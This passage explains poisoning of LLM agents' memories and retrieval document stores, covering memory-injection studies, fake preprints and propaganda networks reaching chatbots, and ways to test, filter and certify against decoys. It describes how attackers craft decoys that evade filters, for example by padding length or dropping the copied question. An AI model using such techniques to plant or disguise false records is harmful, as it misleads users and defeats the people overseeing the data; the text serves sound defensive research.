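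Honest notes already in an agent's memory can make poisoning much less successful. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested a hospital-records agent whose memory all the staff share. The attack, taken from *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025), lets an ordinary user plant notes just by asking the agent questions. The planted notes falsely recorded that one patient's data had moved to another patient's number. On GPT-4o mini, the attack succeeded 62% of the time when the memory started empty, but only 6.67% of the time when it already held six honest notes, two of them about the patient.

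The attack failed for different reasons on different models. When honest notes were present, the share of planted notes that reached GPT-4o mini fell from 100% to about 27%. A Llama model still received nearly all of them but never used the wrong number, apparently because it followed the honest examples. The experiment used one pair of patients and a crude search that compared spelling instead of meaning, so the size of the effect may differ in other systems.

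The success of a decoy also depends on the agent's memory software. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted one decoy in something an agent read during a task, then let the agent carry on with ordinary work. They compared five memory systems on 155 sequences of tasks. The attack worked to some degree on all five, but its success varied widely.

### An invented disease

Fake preprints about an invented disease are the best-known example of decoy documents reaching public chatbots. Nature reported in April 2026 that a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström at the University of Gothenburg had made up bixonimania, a condition that supposedly affects the eyelids after too much screen time, and posted two studies of it on a preprint server. The studies contained obvious clues that they were fake, including a statement that the work was made up.

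Several chatbots nevertheless described the condition as real. Microsoft's Copilot called it relatively rare, and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light. Other researchers later cited the fake work in a journal article, which the journal has since retracted. Before the retraction, a search for the disease could turn up that article, which appeared to be an independent source and was written by people who did not mean to mislead anyone.

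An invented disease makes the attacker's task unusually easy. A search for a name that nobody had used before returns little besides the decoys, and no genuine document states that the disease doesn't exist. The case therefore provides little evidence about how a chatbot would treat two false preprints about a disease with thousands of genuine papers.

It also can't show how the error reached the chatbots. A model might have trained on the preprints, or a chatbot might have found them through a live search. Either would produce the same answer. A link to a preprint would be evidence of a live search, but it wouldn't rule out that the model had also trained on the text. Even a chatbot that had never encountered the preprints might accept a question that assumes the disease exists and guess the symptoms from its name.

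To separate these explanations, a tester would put the same questions to the same version of a model with its search switched on and off, and record the pages it fetched. The tester would also ask about a second invented disease that nobody had written about, to measure how often the model guesses. Only the company could confirm whether the preprints were in the training data. The answer would affect the remedy, because deleting the preprints from a search index would correct only the answers that come from live search.

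### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. The sites seem to attract few human readers, so some researchers suspect that they are meant mainly for the software that collects text for chatbots. If so, the network would be a very large attempt to plant decoys in both training and reference databases.

The strongest evidence that it works came from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported testing ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their responses, and some cited the network's articles as sources.

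Those citations show that the search condition was sometimes met. The one-third figure is weaker evidence of the network's influence. NewsGuard chose claims it already knew the network was spreading, and some of its questions imitated a user who wanted help producing disinformation. Other pro-Russian sources also carry much of the same material, so a chatbot could have picked up a claim without encountering the network.

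Maxim Alyukov and colleagues reached a different conclusion later in 2025, in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. They put 13 questions to four chatbots and found that 5% of the responses repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites, often with a warning that the claims were disputed. The references appeared mainly in answers to narrow questions that reliable outlets had covered little. The researchers therefore attributed them to gaps in information and found little evidence that anyone had successfully manipulated the models.

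The two tests used different questions, so their percentages don't contradict each other. The second test was small and covered only a few chatbots at one point in time, so it can't rule out an effect. I also wouldn't treat gaps and manipulation as competing explanations.

 

A publisher that covers thousands of obscure subjects will eventually be the only source on some of them, whether or not it planned to be. The evidence indicates that chatbots sometimes fetch the network's pages, most often when few other sources are available. No one has proven that the network has changed what any model learned in training.

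A better test would compare the same chatbot with and without the network's sites in its search index, using claims that appear only on those sites. Only the company running the chatbot could do this properly. The operator of a private document store can run such a test more easily, because they have access to the whole store.

### Testing a document store

The keeper starts with a few hundred real user questions, each with a known answer. Questions about facts found only in the organisation's own documents work best, because the model can't answer them from its training. Some questions should have several genuine documents behind them, some only one and some none. Korn left out questions for which the search found no correct document, but bixonimania and the Pravda network suggest that a decoy has the least competition on those questions.

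The system first answers every question with no decoy present. The keeper then works on an isolated copy of the store and plants one false document per question. The first round uses naive false documents, written in the store's usual style. The second uses decoys that state the same wrong answers but fit the attack model, for instance by including the question and calling the honest documents outdated. In each round, the keeper logs whether the search fetched the planted document and sorts the responses into four groups. With invented numbers for 200 questions, the results might look like this:

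| Response | No decoy | Naive false document | Designed decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 176 | 132 | 46 |
| The planted wrong answer | 0 | 48 | 132 |
| Another wrong answer | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Several answers, or none | 14 | 12 | 16 |
| Search fetched the planted document | – | 120 | 196 |

The naive document succeeded for 24% of all questions and 40% of those where the search fetched it. The designed decoy succeeded for 66% of all questions and 67% of those where it was fetched. In this example, the search offers some protection against an honest mistake but almost none against an attacker, so the keeper would gain more by controlling who can add documents or changing how the model weighs them than by adjusting the search. With 200 questions, the overall percentages have a margin of error of about 6 or 7 points.

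Non-answers need their own row, because a system that refused every question would get a perfect score if the keeper counted only wrong answers. Counting every mention of the false claim as a success for the decoy would also be a mistake, since some responses quote the claim in order to reject it. A language model can do most of the sorting, but a person should check a sample from each group.

The keeper can then repeat the test with as many decoys as the attack model allows, varying their style and wording. If the system is an agent that keeps notes, the keeper should then remove the decoys and run several more tasks to see whether the false answer comes back. The test agent also needs a separate memory, or the planted answers could end up in the live system's notes.

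## Screening records and checking whether a screen works

A keeper who has planted test decoys can also use them to judge a screen, which is any check that can reject a record before it affects an answer. The miss rate is the share of decoys that get through the screen, and the false-positive rate is the share of legitimate records that it rejects. Neither rate means much alone, because a screen that rejects every record has a miss rate of zero and one that rejects nothing has a false-positive rate of zero.

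### Five decoys in a million documents

Suppose a store holds a million documents, five of which are decoys, and a screen catches 95% of decoys but wrongly flags 1% of honest documents. On average, it flags fewer than five decoys and about 10,000 honest documents, so only about one alarm in 2,100 is real. At two minutes per alarm, one person would need more than eight working weeks to check them all.

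For n records that include d decoys, with miss rate m and false-positive rate f,

share of alarms that are real = d(1 − m) / [d(1 − m) + (n − d)f].

Catching all five decoys every time would hardly raise the share of alarms that are real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 5 in a million. To show that a screen met this rate, the keeper would have to run it on more than 600,000 genuine documents without a false alarm.

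Screening fewer documents is more practical. Suppose the keeper has good reason to trust 998,000 of the documents, and all five decoys are among the 2,000 that outsiders added recently. The same screen then raises about 20 false alarms, and nearly one alarm in five is real. It therefore makes sense to check a record's origin before checking its content.

### Where a record came from

A provenance check examines where a record came from and whether it has changed, without judging its content. When a record arrives, the software stores its source, the account that submitted it, the time and a hash. At intervals, the database's keeper takes a snapshot, lists the hashes of all the records in it, and signs the list with a private cryptographic key. Before each training run or rebuild of the index, the software recalculates the hashes, compares them with the list, and checks the signature. An intruder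 who edits a record can also change its hash in the list, but can't sign the new list without the key.

This takes little computing. Most of the effort goes into keeping the key away from the people and programs that edit the database, and into sorting out legitimate records that have changed, such as resized web images.

A valid signature shows only that a record has not changed since the keeper signed it. A decoy added before signing still passes, and so does one signed by an employee with access to the key. Ben's altered picture would also pass, because he uploaded it to his own profile.

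### Limits per source and a waiting period

Limiting how many records each source may supply on a subject requires only counting them. If the limit is c, an attacker with n accounts can add at most n × c records on that subject. With a limit of one, the five decoys in a typical PoisonedRAG test would require five accounts. The limit would not stop CorruptRAG, which needs only one decoy.

The effect of a limit per source depends heavily on what the keeper counts as a source. New email accounts are almost free, whereas a verified hospital or university is hard to fake. The Pravda network is many sources if the keeper counts websites, but it may be only one if the keeper counts owners. Limits also hurt honest bulk suppliers, such as a standards body with 3,000 documents. The keeper can exempt that body, but then anyone who steals its account is exempt too.

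A waiting period gives people time to notice a bad record before the system uses it. A one-day delay would keep most vandalism out of Wikipedia snapshots, according to the estimate, but this depends on volunteers checking the articles. If nobody reads a database, waiting only delays the decoy. The bixonimania preprints stayed public long enough for other researchers to cite them, so a short wait would not have kept the preprints out.

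Holding back new records makes the database less current. A hospital can't let a drug recall sit in a queue, so it needs a fast route for urgent documents, and an attacker will try to use that route. But waiting also lets the keeper examine new records as a batch. The ransomware variants at VirusTotal attracted attention because so many similar files arrived within a short time.

### Records that are too similar or too different

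A duplicate test compares hashes to find exact copies, or embeddings to find near-copies. Comparing hashes takes very little computation, but changing one character in a copy defeats it. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of the hash test against PoisonedRAG with five decoys per question. The system answered none of the target questions correctly without a defence, and 13–21% after exact duplicates were removed. Near-copy tests catch more decoys but also reject standard disclaimers, reprinted news and successive versions of the same guideline.

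An outlier test flags records that lie unusually far from the honest ones. Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues tried this on linear classifiers in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018). Decoys optimised to do the most damage were easy to find because the optimisation didn't limit how strange they could look, and removing them prevented much of the damage.

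Ordinary records with flipped labels did less damage to an unprotected classifier but were much harder to detect, so they were the more harmful attack once the screen was in place. A keeper who tests a screen only with the most damaging known poison may therefore choose one that misses such records. In the earlier malware example, a "benign" file with a score of 164 would stand out, but a typical malicious file with the wrong label might not.

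Outlier tests become less reliable as the number of features grows, because the keeper needs more records to learn what is normal. Rare honest records can also look like outliers, so a strict test could remove most of the trucks from a traffic database even if no one has attacked it. Some methods also require the keeper to state in advance what share of the records are outliers. Paudice and colleagues point out that a wrong guess can do considerable harm, especially when there is no attack.

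### Testing a record's effect on accuracy

The screen that Nelson and colleagues tried on spam is called Reject On Negative Impact. The keeper trains one model on a small trusted sample and another on the same sample plus the new record, then compares the two on a separate set of trusted records. Repeating the comparison with several samples makes a chance result less likely.

Testing each record takes at least one extra training run. At one second per run, a million records would take eleven and a half days, and for a large neural network the method is infeasible. Influence functions take less computation and can at least help the keeper decide which records to examine more closely.

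This screen detects only damage that shows up in the trusted test records, so the spam decoys aimed at a single email got past it. The five decoys that made malware detectors flag TikTok barely changed the share of malware caught, so they would probably pass too, unless TikTok was among the test records. A backdoor decoy would pass if none of the test records contained the trigger.

Decoys can also pass a screen because each one has so little effect. In the spam example, 100 messages together ruined the score of a supplier's name, but no single message changed it much. Testing all of an account's records together takes fewer runs than testing each one separately and is more likely to reveal a joint effect.

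The operator of a document store can screen a new document by asking a fixed set of questions with and without it in the store and comparing the answers. This needs no training, but it can't detect a decoy aimed at a question outside the set.

### Filters on fetched documents

The last chance to reject a decoy document comes after the search has fetched it and before the language model reads it. A filter at this stage examines perhaps ten documents instead of a million, and it can compare them with the question and with one another.

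Most questions involve no decoys, but a filter can still reject honest documents when it screens the results. If it wrongly rejects 10% of honest documents, and its errors are independent, it removes at least one from about 65% of ordinary ten-document searches. Removing honest documents can also make an attack easier, because they help protect against decoys. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tested 13 attacks and 7 defences, and also measured the effect of adding many more correct passages to the database. PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions fell from 62% to 11% with a medium number of extra passages and to 3% with a large number. The success rate of CorruptRAG's prose version fell from 88% to 50% and then to 20%.

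The simplest filter rejects text with high perplexity. It works on gibberish, but in the benchmark it reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate only from 62% to 60%. A filter on the length of a passage's embedding, which had worked well against gibberish hubs, reduced it to 61%. According to Xu and colleagues, this weakness is general because many filters rely on decoys looking abnormal, while the newer decoys are fluent and fit in with the surrounding documents.

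RAGuard, the filter that Cheng and colleagues designed, fetches 15 passages instead of five, splits each in half and measures the perplexity of each half. It rejects a passage if the difference between the halves is unusual, if either half has very high perplexity, or if the passage is suspiciously similar to the question. Each limit comes from a sample of passages in the database and cuts off the most extreme 2.5% at one end of the scale. The first test has a limit at both ends, so the three tests together could reject up to 10% of honest passages.

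The filter missed 4–8% of PoisonedRAG's decoys and rejected 3–10% of legitimate passages across three standard collections. After filtering, the system answered at least 97% of the target questions correctly. Cheng and colleagues also tested decoys that GPT-4 or human writers had reworded to look natural. The filter missed 5–7% of GPT-4's versions and 1–2% of the human ones, so human rewording made the decoys easier to catch.

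Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TrustRAG*, rely on decoys for the same question resembling one another. Their first stage sorts the fetched passages into two groups by embedding and looks for a tight group whose members share much of their wording. In the second stage, the language model writes down information about the question from its training, compares this with the remaining passages and discards whatever conflicts or seems irrelevant.

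The first stage does little against a single decoy because there are no other decoys for it to form a group with. With one PoisonedRAG decoy per question on HotpotQA and a 12-billion-parameter model, the attack succeeded 68% of the time without a defence, 54% with the first stage alone and 13% with both stages. Relying on the second stage makes the result depend on what the model already knows, which is a problem for a store of private documents.

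TrustRAG did best in the benchmark, reducing the success rate of each of the seven attacks that aimed at a chosen wrong answer to 3–6% on Natural Questions. But under another attack, which failed completely even without a defence, TrustRAG lowered the share of questions the system answered correctly from 99% to 82%.

When Cheng and colleagues compared TrustRAG with their own filter, TrustRAG missed under 8% of PoisonedRAG's decoys but rejected 55–69% of the honest passages. Even with no attack, it rejected 21–47% of honest passages. Zhou and colleagues evaluated TrustRAG by accuracy and attack success, which don't directly show how much honest evidence a filter removes.

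In *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025), the language model answers the question separately from each fetched document, and a second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The software then keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another. If two sets tie for largest, it keeps the one with the higher-ranked documents, so it would choose documents 1, 2 and 3 over documents 1, 2 and 5.

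Shen and colleagues tested the filter with ten documents per question, one of which contained a planted instruction. With GPT-4o mini on Natural Questions, an instruction in the top-ranked document lowered accuracy from 66.6% to 31.2%. With the filter, accuracy was 59.6% under attack and 66.0% without one, so filtering barely affected ordinary questions. The method relies on uncorrupted documents outnumbering the decoys, since five decoys that agree with one another could form the largest set. Shen and colleagues prove a guarantee only under limits on the number of corrupted documents.

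### When the decoy contains the question

Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, asked whether such filters detect false claims or only signs of how researchers usually make decoys. PoisonedRAG's decoys begin with a word-for-word copy of the target question, so a filter can score well by detecting that copy, even if it can't detect a false claim.

Their main experiment varied only whether the target question appeared at the start of each decoy. They tested the decoys released with PoisonedRAG for Natural Questions with the question in front, as the attack inserts them, and again without it. The attack still worked without the question, since the search fetched 93% of those decoys for their target questions. The table shows several of the filters they tested, along with a trivial rule that rejects any passage containing the question. The last column gives the false-positive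 rate for each version of the test.

| Filter | Time per question | Decoys missed, with the question | Decoys missed, without it | Honest passages rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates and near-copies | 0.4 ms | 67.8% | 98.9% | 0.5%, 0.9% |
| Perplexity | 503 ms | 100% | 100% | 0.5%, 0.5% |
| RAGuard | 487 ms | 19.1% | 76.3% | 6.5%, 6.1% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 125 ms | 0% | 7.0% | 14.9%, 15.3% |
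| Contradictions, as in ReliabilityRAG | 7,258 ms | 93.5% | 86.6% | 45.8%, 38.8% |
| Trivial rule | – | 0% | 88.2% | 2.5%, 2.3% |

RAGuard's miss rate rose from 0.191 to 0.763. On the usual version of the test, the trivial rule had lower error rates of both kinds than RAGuard. The contradiction test did badly on both versions, probably because the decoys made up about half of the passages and supported one another.

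TrustRAG's first stage held up well, missing few decoys, because it looks for passages that resemble one another and there were still five decoys per question. Kumar and Sahaym also ran its released code on the five passages that a search would actually return. When each decoy began with the question, all five passages were decoys for 86 of 100 questions, and the filter left the language model with no documents for 84. Reporting only the share of decoys removed would make this result look nearly perfect.

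They then looked at how other researchers had tested their defences in 21 published evaluations. Of these, 8 verifiably used decoys that contained the question, 5 used decoys with a different giveaway, such as a repeated fragment or an unusual length, 2 used neither, and 6 didn't provide enough information to tell. Twelve of the 21 gave no false-positive rate at the setting the filter would have in use. Three had tried decoys without the question, but none reported how many honest documents the filter rejected in that test.

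### Ranking well and deciding badly

Most filters give each document a suspicion score and reject it if the score is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, legitimate documents score between 0.1 and 0.2, and decoys score between 0.8 and 0.9. If an attacker rewrites the decoys so that they score between 0.3 and 0.4, the filter accepts all the decoys, even though the scores still rank every decoy above every legitimate document.

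Researchers often summarise a filter by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen decoy scores higher than a randomly chosen honest document. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. In this example the AUROC stays at 1 while the miss rate rises from 0% to 100%. A threshold of 0.25 would solve the problem, but the keeper would have to know that the scores had moved to choose it.

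Kumar and Sahaym saw a similar problem in a filter they had trained. Their decoys for a collection of medical abstracts were all shorter than nearly every honest document, and the filter caught every one. When they padded the decoys to a normal length with shuffled words, the AUROC was still 0.953, but the filter missed 98.6% of them. At a threshold that rejected 5% of honest documents, it would have missed 32.1%. The filter had learned to flag short documents. When they retrained it without document length, it missed only 2.6%. The same padding raised the miss rate of TrustRAG's first stage from 0% to 82.7%.

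Sometimes no threshold helps. Padding the medical decoys and also removing the question lowered the AUROC to 0.503, so the scores contained almost no information. However, the search fetched only 18% of those decoys for their target questions, so most would have failed even without a filter.

Tests with decoys that are very easy to detect don't help a keeper choose a threshold, because every threshold looks equally good. In 12 of 26 combinations of collection and attack, three different rules for setting the threshold led to the same decision on every document.

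### How far the study reaches

Kumar and Sahaym acknowledge several limits to their work. They used one small search model, 40 test questions per condition, and four collections of 21,000 to 34,000 documents, whereas many studies use millions. They generated the decoys themselves from published descriptions, except in the Natural Questions test of PoisonedRAG. Their two warning signs, the presence of the question and an unusual length, gave the wrong prediction in 40 of 90 individual cases. Kumar and Sahaym present the signs as a way to spot tests that are too easy, not to predict how a particular filter will perform.

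Kumar and Sahaym also re-implemented most of the defences themselves, including RAGuard. Their version missed 19.1% of the ordinary decoys on Natural Questions, compared with the 3.8% that Cheng and colleagues reported, so the two versions or set-ups differed even before the question was removed from the decoys. Cheng and colleagues' results on reworded decoys don't necessarily contradict the finding, because they don't say whether the question still stood in front of the new text, and Kumar and Sahaym found no released code to check. The rise to 76.3% is good evidence that this kind of filter can depend on the question, but weaker evidence of the original's exact miss rate.

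They tested only one attacker who adapted to a filter, and the filter was their own. The attacker could test each document against the filter up to 500 times, and 97.7% of the decoys got through. They therefore do not claim to have a defence. They also discount their figures for source reputation, because the source's name identified every decoy in their data, which would not happen in a real database.

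### Reading a detection claim

A reader can learn a lot about a claimed detection rate from a few questions.

- How did the testers make the decoys? The reader should look for a copied question, a repeated phrase or an odd length. If a one-line rule does as well as the filter, the test was too easy. Testers should remove these clues one at a time and then together, because different collections have different giveaways.
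- What threshold did they use, and what data did they use to set it? An AUROC doesn't answer this.
- What were both error rates at that threshold? The false-positive rate should include ordinary questions with no decoys present, and the reader should multiply it by the size of their own database.
- What did the language model have left to read? An empty set of documents contains no decoys, but it is little help to the user.
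- Did the attacker know about the screen and adapt to it? Rewording a decoy once is a weak test. The altered decoy must also still be fetched and still state the false claim.

A newer filter does well on the third question. *GuardRAG (2026)* reports that it removes at least 95% of decoys on average in two kinds of attack, and at most 10% of honest documents. Removing 10% of honest documents would be acceptable in some systems, but in a store of a million documents it would mean up to 100,000 false alarms, so the filter is better suited to checking fetched documents than to scanning the whole store.

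*RAGuard (2026)* presents a different defence from the one Cheng and colleagues built, so a claim about one may not hold for the other. The paper describes testing against PoisonedRAG as the most important next step.

### What official guidance and EU law require

In May 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA published the non-binding guidance *AI Data Security* with the NSA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. Besides the hashes mentioned earlier, it recommends trusted data sources, digital signatures on revisions, a signed, append-only log of where data came from, access controls, and a search for anomalies before training. It sets no maximum miss rate or false-positive rate, so a keeper could follow all of it and still not know how many decoys get through.

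The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on the providers of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Article 10 requires providers to manage how they collect, label and clean data for training, validation and testing, and to keep track of its origin. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Correctly labelled decoys could meet the requirement that data be free of errors.

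Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. Like NIST's, its definition of poisoning refers to training data. A decoy in a document store fits better under the article's broader duty to resist outsiders who exploit a system's weaknesses to change its output. Neither article specifies which screen to use or how well it must work.

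The Act as passed in 2024 applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses listed in its Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Providers can find the date that applies to their system in the current consolidated text of the Act.

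## Proving that a few decoys cannot change an answer

A detection rate describes only the decoys that the testers tried, and an attacker can write different ones. A certificate is a proof that no set of decoys up to a stated number can change a given answer. The proof depends on the number of decoys, not their content, so it holds even if the attacker has read the defence's source code.

A certificate is weaker than a detection rate in other ways. It covers one query, so a proof for a photo of Anna does not apply to a photo of Ben. It also covers one kind of access, so a proof against added records may not hold against an employee who can edit old ones. And it shows only that an answer would stay the same, even if that answer is wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test queries that a system answers correctly and whose answers provably stay the same with up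 to m decoys. Xu and colleagues warn against ranking certified accuracy against attack success rates, because the two kinds of study assume different attackers and budgets.

### One vote for each part of the database

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training database into parts, trains a separate model on each part and lets the models vote. Suppose there are 101 parts, and 70 models classify a file as harmless while 31 classify it as malicious. An added record goes into one part, so it can affect only one model. At worst, it changes that model's vote from "harmless" to "malicious", which shrinks the lead by two. Nineteen decoys can therefore reduce the result to 51 to 50 at worst, which leaves the answer unchanged, but a twentieth could make it 50 to 51 and reverse the answer.

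If the winner has a votes and the runner-up has b, the number of added records that the answer is certain to withstand is

r = ⌊(a − b − t) / 2⌋,

where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down.

The keeper can use this formula without a clean copy of the database. If the current database gives 70 to 31 and at most 19 of its records are decoys, removing the decoys would not change the answer either.

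Deleting a record counts the same as adding one, but editing a record counts twice, because the old version may leave one part while the new version enters another. The example therefore withstands only nine edits. The certificate can also cover backdoors. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), this requires that the trigger would not fool the models if they were trained on clean data.

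### What the models must not share

The proof fails if one decoy can affect more than one model, so the rule that assigns a record to a part must depend on that record alone. If the software assigned records to the parts in turn as they arrived, one extra record would move every later record to a different part. Levine and Feizi add up an image's pixel values, divide by the number of parts and use the remainder to choose the part. They also sort the records within each part and fix the random numbers used in training, so that the same records always produce the same model.

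Less obvious links between the models can also invalidate the proof. Levine and Feizi started from code that scaled every image using constants calculated from the whole training set, so one decoy could have slightly affected all the models. They changed the code to calculate the constants separately for each part of the training set. *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example* (2026) describes a similar risk in software that writes small programs from examples. If the software learns building blocks from all the examples at once, one corrupted example can change several votes.

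Many organisations would fine-tune 101 copies of the same downloaded model. The certificate would then cover decoys in their own data, but not in the downloaded model's training data.

### What the vote costs in accuracy

A vote can withstand at most half as many decoys as there are parts. Using more parts raises this limit but leaves each model with less data. Levine and Feizi's results show both effects. The last column gives the number of added or deleted images at which certified accuracy is 50%.

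| Training images | Parts | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote, no attack | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| 50,000 CIFAR-10 photos | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
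| 50,000 CIFAR-10 photos | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| 50,000 CIFAR-10 photos | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | – |

With 3,000 parts, each digit model trains on about 20 images and is wrong half the time, yet the vote is right 93% of the time. Photos are harder to learn from a few examples. Even with only 50 parts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 70%, whereas the network that Fowl and colleagues trained on all the clean images reached almost 95%. They used a different network, so the gap isn't all due to the vote. In return, the keeper gets protection against nine decoys, or 0.018% of the database.

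Training takes less extra time than the number of models suggests, because each model has little to learn. The 50 photo models took about 75 minutes in total on one graphics processor, and the 1,000 models took about five hours. However, every query has to go through all the models.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests that no method could do much better. The conjecture is that if a task takes at least n honest records to learn, the number of decoys that a database of N records can withstand is roughly proportional to N/n. The partition method comes within a constant factor of this limit if each model learns as efficiently as possible from its data. A keeper who wants a stronger certificate therefore needs more data or a way to learn from fewer records.

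If the attacker can change only labels, all the models can safely share what they learn from the unlabelled images, which makes it easier for each model to learn from fewer examples. Using this method with the training data split into 1,000 parts, Levine and Feizi reached 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and certified accuracy was still 50% with 392 changed labels. The certificate assumes that every image is genuine, so it doesn't cover added records. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) calculates the exact number of label changes that an answer withstands, whereas most certificates give a safe underestimate.

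A system can withstand many more decoys than anyone can prove it will. *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (2026) tested the partition method against one attack. Targeted errors stayed below 1% with up to 15% of the samples poisoned, and rose to 28% with 40% poisoned. Proving resistance to added records equal to 15% of the database would require dividing it into parts of about three records each. The test results are encouraging but apply only to that attack.

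Researchers have also developed certificates that don't rely on votes. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) calculates the range of parameters that training could reach if some records were poisoned. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses training methods that limit each record's effect and add random noise. It still uses the partition method, with 100 to 200 parts, as a baseline.

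### Votes among nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour classifier finds the k records closest to the query and returns the most common label among them. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* that this is already a vote, so it comes with a certificate that a limited number of decoys cannot change the answer.

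Suppose 11 neighbours vote 9 to 2. Each decoy that joins them displaces one neighbour, and at worst it votes for the runner-up and displaces one that voted for the winner. Three decoys could make the vote 6 to 5, and a fourth could make it 5 to 6, so the answer withstands three. The formula is the same as for the partition method, but an edited record counts only once here, because it can replace only one neighbour.

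In the earlier face-search example, Anna had a 5–0 vote before the volunteers added their decoys. Two decoys cannot change that result, but three under Ben's name would be enough to reverse it. A service that returns only the top match has no such protection, because one decoy can become the top match.

A system must use thousands of neighbours to withstand hundreds of decoys. Jia and colleagues used 5,000 in their main tests, which is possible with ten classes of digits or photos but not in a face gallery with a few pictures of each person. Using more neighbours also lowered accuracy when there was no attack.

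They also tested a version that counts every record within a fixed distance of the query, which makes it possible to certify several queries together. For example, an attacker with three decoys might be able to change either of two answers but not both. Certifying each query separately would give a certified accuracy of zero for the pair, but certifying them jointly gives one half.

With 1,000 poisoned records among the handwritten digits, this version's certified accuracy was 40.8 percentage points higher than the partition method's. Part of that gap arose because Jia and colleagues allowed edits, which count double for the partition method, so 1,000 edits could have overturned even a unanimous vote of its 2,500 models.

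Better embeddings help too. When Jia and colleagues used CLIP to compare CIFAR-10 photos, certified accuracy with 500 poisoned records rose by 43 points. They assumed that nobody had poisoned CLIP itself, which was trained on 400 million pairs of images and text.

### Reading each document separately

A RAG system is harder to certify, because its answers are sentences and the language model reads all the fetched documents together. A single decoy can contain an instruction to distrust the other documents. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which avoids this by having the model answer from each passage separately and using software to combine the answers.

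For multiple-choice questions, the software takes one vote from each passage the search fetches. Suppose it fetches ten passages, and one decoy pushes out the lowest-ranked, leaving nine honest passages. If the leading choice is at least two votes ahead among those nine, the decoy's single vote can't change the result.

A simple vote doesn't work for questions whose correct answer can be worded in different ways, such as "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest". One version of RobustRAG instead extracts the keywords from each answer and keeps those that occur in enough answers. The language model then writes the final answer from these keywords, without seeing the passages. If a keyword must occur in at least two answers, one decoy alone can't add "Fuji" to the list. To certify a question, the software finds the keywords that one decoy could push over the threshold, tries every combination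 of them, and checks that the final answer is right each time.

A second version works one token at a time. It adds up the probabilities that the separate readings give to each possible next token. A probability can't exceed 1, so one decoy can add at most 1 to any token's total.

The table shows results for Llama 2, a small model with 7 billion parameters, when one of the ten passages is a decoy. The multiple-choice results use the vote, and all the others use the keyword version. The biography results are scores out of 100 instead of percentages.

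| Task | No defence, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, news questions | 79.0% | 78.0% | 69.0% |
| Short answers, news questions | 61.0% | 64.0% | 34.0% |
| Short answers, Natural Questions | 57.0% | 56.0% | 31.0% |
| Short biographies | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |

A certified accuracy of 34% leaves the other 66% of questions without a guarantee, but attacks wouldn't necessarily succeed on them. In Xiang and colleagues' tests with real attacks, the success rate was never above 15%. They measured certified accuracy on 100 questions per collection, with known answers and unpoisoned passages, so it describes the system in general, not whether a particular live answer is safe.

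Accuracy falls slightly for short answers and more for long ones, because a list of keywords leaves out much of what a biography should contain. The token version does better when there is no attack, scoring 70.6 on the biographies, but its certified score is lower, at about 39. RobustRAG took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long per question as an undefended system.

Later tests found larger losses. With GPT-4o mini, Shen and colleagues found that the keyword version lowered the biography score from 81.0 to 61.2, and accuracy on Natural Questions from 66.6% to 60.4%. In tests of RAGSentinel, described below, RobustRAG was 55% accurate on HotpotQA, whose questions often require facts from two documents, compared with 76% for the undefended system, both using Llama 3.1. A model that reads each passage alone can't connect a fact in one with a fact in another.

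### The guarantee behind ReliabilityRAG

ReliabilityRAG filters the fetched documents, keeping the largest set whose answers don't contradict one another. It loses less accuracy because the language model reads the remaining documents together. Its simplest guarantee assumes a perfect test for contradictions, so that genuine documents all agree with one another and every decoy contradicts all of them. As long as decoys make up less than half of the fetched documents, the largest consistent set is exactly the genuine ones.

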